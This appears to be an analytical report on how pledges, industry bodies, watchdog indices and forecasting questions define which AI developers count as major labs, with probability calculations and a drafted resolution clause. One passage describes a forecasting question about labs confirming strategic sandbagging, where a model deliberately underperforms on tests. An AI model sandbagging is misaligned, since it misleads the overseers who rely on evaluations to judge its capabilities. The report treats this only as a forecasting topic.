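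Membership is therefore fairly good evidence that a company is important to frontier AI, though not necessarily as a developer, but absence from the Forum is poor evidence that a company is unimportant. xAI is not a member, yet its Grok 4.6 was within a year of the best models in September 2026, so it would probably have met the capability condition. It may have failed a safety condition or never applied. Representatives of existing members also sit on the Forum's board, so a newcomer has to join a body that its competitors oversee.

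Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a smaller group. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that their model is FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. But American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. The three companies' body could write standards for all frontier developers, but Meta or xAI would be free to ignore them.

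The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance, by contrast, has a broad membership. It began with 40 members and had more than 120 by the time Amazon joined, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI*. Members include Visa and Uber, which have good reasons to care about the security of AI agents but are not AI labs.

### A watchdog's choice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. For the first edition, in December 2024, it chose Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI for their expected ability to build the most powerful models in the following year, and added Zhipu to make the selection more international. By December 2025 the institute had added DeepSeek and Alibaba.

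This is close to a capability test, except that the institute uses its judgement and looks ahead. The test doesn't depend on a company's attitude to safety. xAI and DeepSeek received poor grades, and a list that relied on their cooperation might have left them out.

METR's record of safety frameworks depends more on the companies' own choices. It covers companies that have published a framework, and it lists others as missing one if they promised one at Seoul. Mistral is therefore listed as missing a framework, but DeepSeek is not, because it made no such promise.

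### The eight companies

The table includes later signatories of the two older pledges. It uses the first signatories of the European code, the Forum's members as of June 2025, and the December 2025 edition of the Safety Index.

| Company | White House 2023–24 | Seoul | Chinese commitments | EU code | White House accord 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
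| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | One chapter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

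Nvidia is on as many of these lists as xAI, if the one chapter xAI signed doesn't count. DeepSeek's best model was far ahead of Nvidia's in September 2026, but DeepSeek has signed none of the Western pledges and appears on a Western list only because a critic put it there.

Safe Superintelligence appears on none of these lists. Most of the pledges commit companies to testing models before release or publishing information about them, so a company with nothing to release has little reason to sign. Safe Superintelligence was also founded after the first companies signed the White House and Seoul commitments.

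The oldest lists are out of date. Inflection was one of the first seven signatories in 2023, and it signed again at Seoul two months after Microsoft hired away its leaders. Stability AI, which signed with the September 2023 group, was a leading developer of image generators at the time, but its models aren't close to the best general-purpose models of 2026. Organisers rarely remove names, because pledges have no procedure for deciding that a company no longer matters.

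### Selection at a government's discretion

Whoever draws up an invitation list has some discretion over which companies to include, but a company loses little by being left out. Discretion matters more when a government can decide, case by case, which companies' models to test or delay.

In the summary of its federal blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If this is true, the officials responsible would be keeping an unpublished list of the developers that count as major labs.

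The claim is so far unconfirmed, and ARI doesn't name a blocked model, company or official order alongside it. News accounts of the September accord give a different impression of the administration. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Hindustan Times reports that Trump has continued to support rapid development. According to press reports, the best-documented delay of the period, to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, followed the company's own tests.

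This doesn't refute ARI's allegation, because officials can ask for a delay by phone, and a company that agrees may prefer to present the delay as its own decision. But the only established fact is that an advocacy group made the allegation, which is not enough to treat government intervention as a sign that a lab is major.

ARI's own proposal would limit such a power by letting only senior officials in offices named by the law issue an emergency order to halt a developer's work. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A developer could then find out why it had been singled out and contest the decision. The European Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold has similar protections.

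The Trump administration may eventually publish its own criterion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of September 29 required a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, by November 28. Officials could use that definition to decide whose models come under a later rule, though a definition of a technology doesn't identify companies by itself.

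### From "signed" to "major", and back

One way to test these lists is to compare them with the ten developers that, on September 3, 2026, had a model within a year of the best on Epoch's index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Thinking Machines, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu).

| List | Companies on it | Of these, within a year of the best | Missing from the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
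| White House 2023–24 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Seoul, with additions | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| EU code, first signatories | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| White House accord 2026 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| AI Safety Index | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The EU row leaves out xAI, which signed only one chapter. Comparing a 2023 list with the models of 2026 puts the older pledges at a disadvantage, but a writer who uses an old list today makes the same comparison.

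By this measure, 14 of the 20 Seoul signatories are not major, and neither are 23 of the 26 companies that first signed the European code. Signing is a much better indicator for the 2026 accord, where Nvidia is the only signatory that isn't major. For every pledge, a company's absence is unreliable evidence that it isn't major. Even the Seoul list, the most complete, leaves out four of the ten major companies, three of which are Chinese.

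The Safety Index matches the capability test most closely. It includes no company that fails the test and omits only two that pass, Moonshot and Thinking Machines. This is partly because the institute set out to choose developers by capability and updated its selection more recently than most of the other lists were updated. A company also can't keep itself off the index.

When the lists are combined, a company's third appearance adds much less evidence that it is major than its first, because the lists aren't independent of one another. All seven companies from July 2023 reappeared at Seoul, and the Forum's six members are those seven without Inflection. A government planning a summit naturally starts with the guests from the last one.

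The claim that "the leading labs have agreed" also needs care when the organisers chose the labs. The British government invited companies to Seoul, published the names of those that accepted, and described them as the most significant in the world. It could have described them the same way if half of the invited companies had declined, so readers need a list of leading labs from another source to check the description.

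Zuckerberg told reporters that the 2026 accord was one "that the whole industry could come to". Its signatories included five of the ten leading developers by the capability measure above, all of them American. Eight days after the signing, the only other American developer in the ten, Thinking Machines, fell more than a year behind the best. The accord therefore came close to covering all the leading American labs, but it did not cover the leading labs worldwide, because no Chinese developer signed it. Three of the Chinese developers have models that anyone can download.

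## How forecasting questions define the labs they cover

A forecasting question has to define which developers it covers in a few sentences. Forecasters reasonably object if the resolution criteria, the text that decides the outcome, change after they have made their predictions. The European Commission can designate a developer that its compute threshold missed, but a question writer usually can't change the scope after the question opens.

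Most examples here come from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy, and Manifold, where the market price serves as the probability.

### Lists of labs

The simplest way to define the labs a question covers is to name them in a closed list. Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run* covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under its detailed criteria, it will resolve Yes if one of them states by the end of 2027 that an AI agent started and managed, by itself, a training run costing at least $10 million. The list leaves no doubt about which companies count, but a statement from xAI or DeepSeek would not resolve the question, even though the title refers to "any frontier AI company". The title also gives the minimum cost as $1 million, so a trader who read only the title would be betting on an easier event.

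*Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging* is about models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. It lists five "Western" labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI. Mistral is also Western but isn't listed, so it doesn't count. The model must also be a listed lab's flagship or have an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, so a small side project at Meta wouldn't qualify.

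Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced with >$1B total compute* lists the same five names, followed by "etc.", which leaves unclear which other developers could cause a Yes. Few start-ups could spend $1 billion on one run, so most of the possible disputes concern rich companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba. The "etc." would do more harm in a question about something cheap, such as publishing a safety policy, because it could let in hundreds of firms.

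A question about newcomers can instead list the labs it excludes. Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* defines a new lab as anyone except OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Google, Meta, "Mixtral", xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and their parents and subsidiaries. "Mixtral" is presumably a mistake for Mistral, the company that makes the Mixtral models.

The author added Nvidia and Microsoft to the original list after traders mentioned them. One trader had suggested Nvidia along with 01.AI, Alibaba, Cohere, Reka and Zhipu, but the author added only Nvidia from that group and then froze the list. Alibaba therefore counts as a new lab, although it is older than OpenAI. The market's price of 90% is partly a forecast about established Chinese companies, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the chance that a start-up will catch up.

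Metaculus' question *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) counts only labs that become leading within two years of being founded. An early forecast gave a 49% chance of zero or one such lab, and a 36% chance of two or three.

Traders in the Manifold market also asked whether a lab could qualify by fine-tuning somebody else's open model. The market's creator was at first inclined to allow it, but he excluded such models after others pointed out that if the best model in the world had open weights, dozens of organisations could release nearly identical versions and share first place. The ruling was sensible, but it slightly changed the terms for anyone who had already bet.

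### Tests of compute and rank

Arb Research, a small research firm, wrote a list of questions about the future of AI that Metaculus later used as the basis for its Future of AI series. The list defines a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, has performed a training run using at least 1% as much compute as the largest run up to that time.

In symbols, a lab is leading on date *t* if it performed a run of *C* operations on some date *s*, where *s* falls in the two years up to *t* and

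*C* ≥ *M*(*s*) ÷ 100

Here *M*(*s*) is the size of the largest run up to date *s*. The comparison uses the date of the lab's own run, so a rival's later, larger run can't disqualify the lab. The lab drops out after two years unless it trains another model that is large enough.

This changes the result for DeepSeek, whose V3 model failed the earlier factor-of-a-hundred test when compared with a larger run. When DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, no model in Epoch's data had reached 10^26, so Arb's cut-off was below 10^24 and V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, passed easily. V3 alone would have qualified DeepSeek as a leading lab until late 2026.

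Falcon 180B, released in 2023, passes for the same reason, so the Technology Innovation Institute would have counted as a leading lab until 2025. Training Mistral Large 2 would have passed 10^24 FLOP after only about 1.4 trillion tokens, so Mistral almost certainly qualifies too. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia qualify comfortably, and xAI qualifies with Grok-3 at the latest. In the spring of 2025, the definition would have covered seven of the eight test companies, with only Safe Superintelligence in doubt.

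So Arb's test is poor at identifying the most prominent labs, but its limit is so generous that rough estimates are enough to decide most cases.

A stricter compute question needs a rule for disputed estimates. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) concerns a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The organisers rely first on the developer's own statement. If there is none, they wait for an estimate from Epoch AI, or consult experts or other research groups if Epoch has stopped producing estimates. An Epoch estimate can settle the question regardless of Epoch's confidence in it, even if Epoch labels it "speculative". This is defensible because there is often no other figure, but it means that forecasters are partly predicting Epoch's methods.

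Leaderboards give a quicker answer. In *Among the best (highest ranked) large language model (LLM) of each organization* (2025), Good Judgment Open asked where xAI would rank on Chatbot Arena at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on October 17, 2025. Each organisation was ranked by its best model, so one company couldn't fill several places. Leaderboards' weaknesses as measures of capability matter less here because the question is explicitly about rank.

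Forecasting questions differ in how they settle ties. Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December* reproduces rules under which the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins. Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* was to split the payout equally between the two tied companies, while a trader there quoted a rule from the real-money exchange Kalshi under which a tied company doesn't win. If Google and xAI tied for the relevant place, holders of Google shares would get the full payout under the first rule and holders of xAI shares would get nothing. Each would get half under the second rule and nothing under the third.

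### The Metaculus series on "Frontier AI labs"

In May 2023, Metaculus opened several questions about "Frontier AI labs", defined by training compute. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, which copied one of these questions, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the labs that qualified on April 28 of that year. For a joint statement to count, at least three of its signatories had to meet the definition on the day they signed, whether or not they were on that list.

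*Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved Yes on September 6, 2023, four months after it opened. The Emirati Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B the same day. A commenter on Manifold's *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important* credited the Emirates with the first frontier model from outside the United States, citing a related Metaculus question. Falcon was probably the reason for the Yes, though this is an inference from the matching dates and one comment.

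If a test required a training run within a factor of ten of the largest, whether a model passed would have depended on its release date. Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it would have passed as long as the largest run was no bigger than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Three months after Falcon's release, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model of Falcon's size released at the end of the year would have failed.

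*Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved Yes on May 28, 2024, but *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* (Metaculus, 2024) had already resolved Yes on February 15. Going by these two results, China had a frontier model more than three months before it had a frontier lab, which makes no sense in ordinary English because some lab must have trained the model. Either the two questions used different tests or the people resolving them acted on different evidence. A forecaster who assumed that "frontier" meant the same thing in both could have been wrong about the date.

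If Falcon did settle the first question, the lab behind it was probably not a major lab in the ordinary sense, because hardly anyone would have put it in the same tier as OpenAI. The result is still useful evidence of which governments could pay for a large training run, which may be what a reader interested in geopolitics wanted to know. The Chinese result looks more reasonable in hindsight. By September 2026, four Chinese developers had models within a year of the best on Epoch's index, although the lab behind the 2024 resolution may not have been among them.

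*How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) drew an estimate of six from 67 forecasters, with a range of about 4.6 to 8.1 in November 2025. The number means little without the definition of a frontier lab, since Epoch's index alone gave anywhere from two to ten labs in September 2026, depending on the lag allowed.

Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) stood at 0.5% in November 2025 and later resolved No.

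### Any lab, every lab or at least three

Anyone writing a question about several labs must also decide how many of them have to act for it to resolve Yes. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs have merge and assist clauses*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind separately. A merge-and-assist clause is a promise to stop competing with another project that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. On January 1, 2025, the answer was Yes for OpenAI and No for the other two. A single question would have resolved Yes if it required a clause from any of the three labs, and No if it required one from all of them.

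If each of *n* labs has the same probability *p* of doing something, and the labs act independently, then:

probability that at least one does it = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

probability that all of them do it = *p*^*n*

Suppose each lab independently has a 3% chance of an unusual event, such as abandoning its safety policy. The probability that at least one major lab does so is 8.7% if the definition covers three labs and 30.6% if it covers twelve. If each lab instead has a 90% chance of meeting a commitment, the probability that all major labs meet it falls from 72.9% with three labs to 28.2% with twelve. Two forecasters could agree about every individual lab and still give answers to the first question that differ by a factor of more than three, because they had different lists in mind.

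Labs don't act independently, though. They face the same laws, buy from the same chip makers and react to each other. Suppose that 2 percentage points of each lab's 3% chance come from a shared cause, such as a new law, that would make every lab act at once, and that the rest is independent for each lab. For the 90% event, suppose there is an 8% chance of a shared obstacle that would stop all of them.

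| Labs covered | Any, independent | Any, with a shared cause | All, independent | All, with a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 5.0% | 72.9% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% | 80.6% |
| 12 | 30.6% | 13.3% | 28.2% | 70.7% |

Each lab's probability is still 3% or 90%. The shared cause makes the length of the list matter less. If the labs always acted together, a question about "any" lab or "all" labs would have the same probability as a question about a single lab, however long the list was.

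Competition can make outcomes for different labs mutually exclusive. For example, only one company can be the first to develop AGI. When Metaculus asked which company it would be, forecasters gave Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%. The probability that it will be one of the three is the sum, 81.1%. Treating the outcomes as independent would give 61.4%.

It is also unrealistic to assign every lab the same probability. Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) took separate forecasts for 17 companies, ranging from 50% for Google DeepMind and 25% for Microsoft down to 1% for Baidu. If the companies acted independently, there would be an 85% chance that at least one had its models evaluated. If their decisions were as closely correlated as possible, the chance would be 50%, the figure for Google DeepMind alone.

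The expected number of companies is the sum of the 17 individual probabilities, about 1.6, and correlation doesn't affect it. This is a good reason to ask about each lab separately when a site has enough forecasters. Readers can then apply their own definition of "major", although they still have to estimate how closely the labs' decisions are linked.

Whether a definition includes borderline labs matters most when those labs are the most likely to cause the event being forecast. The 2026 part of Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* stood at 50% before it resolved Yes. A lab that barely qualifies as leading is probably smaller than the others and more likely to have no safety team, so a broader definition adds the labs most likely to trigger a Yes.

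When a question asks about every lab, a generous definition of a lab makes No more likely. Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab* asks about collaboration on safety research on January 1, 2030, and forecasters gave Yes an 11% chance when last checked. The answer is No if even one qualifying lab works alone. If only two labs qualified, a single joint project between them would be enough for a Yes.

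The "at least three" wording is the most sensitive to correlation between labs' decisions. If four labs each have a 3% chance of acting, the chance that three or more act is about 0.01% if their decisions are independent and 3%, almost 300 times as high, if they always act together. The independent figure does not apply to a joint statement, because the signatories have to agree on a text. A forecaster would do better to estimate the chance that somebody organises such a statement and then the chance that enough of the right labs sign it.

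### What counts as an announcement

Metaculus ran two versions of a question about whether a major lab would claim AGI in 2025. One was part of an autumn tournament and resolved No. The other opened in December 2024, and by November 2025 its 371 forecasters put the chance at 1%. At odds that low, the exact meaning of "claim" makes little difference. It would have mattered more in a 2026 edition, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "I think we've achieved AGI". Anyone resolving the question would have had to decide whether Nvidia counted as a major lab, whether "we" meant Nvidia, and whether a chief executive's passing remark was a claim by the company.

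Forecasting questions cause the fewest arguments when they resolve on an official document. The Manifold question about autonomous training runs accepts a statement in a company's newsroom, technical blog, report or paper, or in a published document that sets out what its AI agents may do. The document must also say that the agent worked without human approval of each step. If a lab let an agent run the whole project but described it vaguely, the question would resolve No. That is fair if forecasters know they are predicting what companies publish, but it would be a bad way to find out what the companies actually do.

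A chief executive's remark carries more authority than an employee's, but people are less careful in interviews than in documents that lawyers have checked. Question writers can reasonably count such remarks if they are on the record, unhedged and about the speaker's own company. A remark like Huang's would then not count, because he said "I think".

Counting employees' posts would make a false Yes much more likely. If a lab has 5,000 employees and each has a one in 100,000 chance of posting an unauthorised claim during the year, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will. If forecasters would otherwise put the question at 1%, most of the probability would then come from such posts. Research papers are harder to classify because companies often approve them, but their authors may work for several institutions.

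A leak can be good evidence that a company has trained a model, but not that it has announced one. FutureSearch allows for leaked evidence when forecasting labs that release nothing, and compares this to how leaks and outside experts established the standing of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos.

The question about sandbagging can resolve Yes even on "credible private confirmation" from a lab or a named auditor. Forecasters can't check such confidential evidence, so they have to trust whoever resolves the question. The question's title mentions confirmation by a lab but not by auditors, so anyone who reads only the title wouldn't expect auditors to count.

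Other question titles refer to an announcement that the criteria don't require. The Manifold market on a $1 billion training run could resolve Yes based on Epoch AI's calculation from the disclosed amount of compute and the market price of chips, even if the lab doesn't disclose the cost.

A question can also depend on the reason a lab gives for its actions. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause* required one of the three labs to announce, before 2026, that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size and to cite safety. A one-day pause would have counted if the lab announced it and cited safety, but a six-month pause would not have counted if the lab didn't announce it or blamed a chip shortage. An early reading of Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) put the chance at 2.5%, and by November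 2025 it was 0.1%, but neither figure measures how likely the labs were to slow down.

Finally, a statement and the event it describes can fall on different sides of a cutoff date. As worded, the question about autonomous runs requires the statement to appear between April 2026 and the end of 2027 but sets no date for the run itself, so a lab could satisfy it with a statement about a run from 2025. RAND's question covers only future events, so the organisers void it if new information shows that a model published before the question opened had already reached 10^27 FLOP.

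### When labs change, and who decides

The market on whether xAI would be a major lab accounted for a possible sale. If an existing top lab absorbed xAI before the market closed, the question would resolve No. If a company that was not yet a major player, such as Apple, bought it, the question could still resolve Yes. SpaceX's 2026 purchase of xAI would have been a similar case if it had happened earlier.

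The clause distinguishes between a competitor disappearing and a competitor changing owners, both of which are usually called an "acquisition". But the author still has to decide whether the buyer is a major lab, which was the question traders couldn't agree on. They would have had the same disagreement about Nvidia if it had been the buyer.

How a question treats a merger also changes the correct probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a larger company will absorb a lab this year, and a 30% chance that the lab will release a leading model if it stays independent. If the question resolves No after a merger, the probability of Yes is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. If a merger annuls the question, forecasters should say 30%, because their answers will count only if the lab stays independent. Both figures follow from the same expectations, so a newspaper would be wrong to report them as a disagreement.

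Defining a lab as the whole corporation can also let events unrelated to its AI models resolve a question. Suppose a question asks whether a government will nationalise an AI lab, and any company with an AI research division qualifies. A state takeover to rescue a bankrupt carmaker that also works on self-driving cars could then resolve the question as "yes". The question's author should specify whether the event has to involve the division that trains the models.

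A forecasting question needs a rule for when a new lab starts to count. A list fixed on the opening day is predictable but leaves out labs that emerge later. Testing membership on the day of the event, as the joint-statement question did, includes newcomers, but nobody knows in advance exactly which labs will count. Testing it on the closing date is usually the worst choice, because a lab that qualifies in December could make the question resolve Yes for something it did in March.

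Someone has to rule on the cases that the criteria don't settle. On Manifold, the creator of the xAI market promised not to trade in it, which removed one conflict of interest, but traders complained that he left requests for clarification unanswered. An earlier copy of the market showed a price of 57% in December 2024, and the price was 31% in January while traders waited for the decision. Some holders suggested cancelling the market or paying out a fraction, arguing that reasonable people had read the criteria differently.

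Arb Research proposed a "resolution council" that would make a good-faith best estimate on questions that cannot be settled any other way. A panel is less likely than a single author to rely on an idiosyncratic idea of a major lab. It also allows questions about things that no index measures, such as the first training run by a lab that publishes nothing. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's decision, so they should know its members and voting rule before they forecast. A panel works best when it applies an existing definition to difficult cases, because if it also has to invent the definition, its members face the same dispute that arose over xAI.

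A question that relies on an official process may have to be annulled, or cancelled without scoring anyone, if a new government ends that process. This probably happened to Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), which asked about a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters put the probability at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump revoked the order that required developers to report training runs of that size to the government. A fallback source such as Epoch AI might have saved the question, though the answer would then no longer have been the government's.

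Conditional questions are designed so that the branch whose condition isn't met is annulled. For Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, forecasters predicted the arrival of AGI twice, once assuming that three frontier labs would promise to limit their models and once assuming that they wouldn't. The median date was May 2030 with the promise and April 2028 without it. No such promise came, so Metaculus annulled the first branch. That makes it impossible to check whether the forecasters were right about the effect of a promise, and the two-year gap is weak evidence anyway because there were only 15 forecasters.

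### A worked question

The question about autonomous training runs has a clear event and a narrow scope, so it is a convenient one to repair. A version for 2027 could ask: "Will any major AI lab announce in 2027 that an AI agent started and managed a training run costing more than $10 million?" The definitions of "started", "managed" and "costing" could stay as they are. The scope clause might read:

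1. The major labs are Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, xAI and Z.ai. One qualifying announcement by one of them is enough.
2. Another developer joins the list on the day Epoch AI publishes a score for one of its models that equals or exceeds the best score from a year before that day. A fine-tuned version of someone else's model doesn't qualify its maker. Announcements made before a developer joined don't count. No lab leaves the list during 2027 for falling behind, and if Epoch stops publishing scores, no more can join.
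3. A lab keeps its place under a new name or a new owner. After a merger, the place belongs to the unit that continues to develop the lab's models, and the owner's other businesses don't count. Staff who leave don't take the place with them. If no unit continues the work, the place lapses and the question continues.
4. An announcement is a statement on the lab's or its owner's website or official account, in a report or paper that either of them publishes, or on the record by the chief executive of either. It must be unhedged and describe a run that the lab itself carried out. Leaks, outside estimates and posts by other staff don't count unless the lab confirms them in one of these ways in 2027.
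5. The run may have taken place earlier. If a listed lab made a qualifying announcement before January 1, 2027, the organisers annul the question. They don't annul it for any other reason.
6. Three judges, named when the question opens and with no stake in the result, settle disputes by majority vote within 14 days of the deadline. They use only evidence that was public by December 31, 2027. If that evidence doesn't establish a Yes, the question resolves No.

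The list consists of the ten developers whose models were within a year of the best model on Epoch's index in early September 2026, plus Safe Superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence is included by name because it releases nothing, so the second provision could never add it. Nvidia, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute are not on the initial list but would join if they built a good enough model.

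The question would resolve Yes if SpaceX announced such a run by the team that develops Grok, but not if SpaceX's rocket engineers did the run. If Nvidia bought Reflection, the purchase would not add either company to the list. A claim by an OpenAI researcher on a personal account would not count on its own, but it would if OpenAI's official account confirmed it the next day.

The wider scope changes the forecast, so someone who had already forecast the original question would need to work out a new probability. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have an independent 10% chance of making such an announcement and the other eight have 2% each. The chance of at least one announcement is 27.1% for the original list of three and 1 − 0.9^3 × 0.98^8, or 38.0%, for the list of eleven. Shared causes would lower both figures.

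A small recalculation by Epoch could add a developer under the second provision, but that would rarely change this question's result, because the added developer matters only if it then announces a qualifying run.

A version of the question about every major lab would need different rules. It should drop the second provision and fix its list of labs on January 1, because a newcomer that joined in December could turn an almost certain Yes into a No. It should also leave out Safe Superintelligence, because a lab that announces nothing would make a Yes almost impossible.
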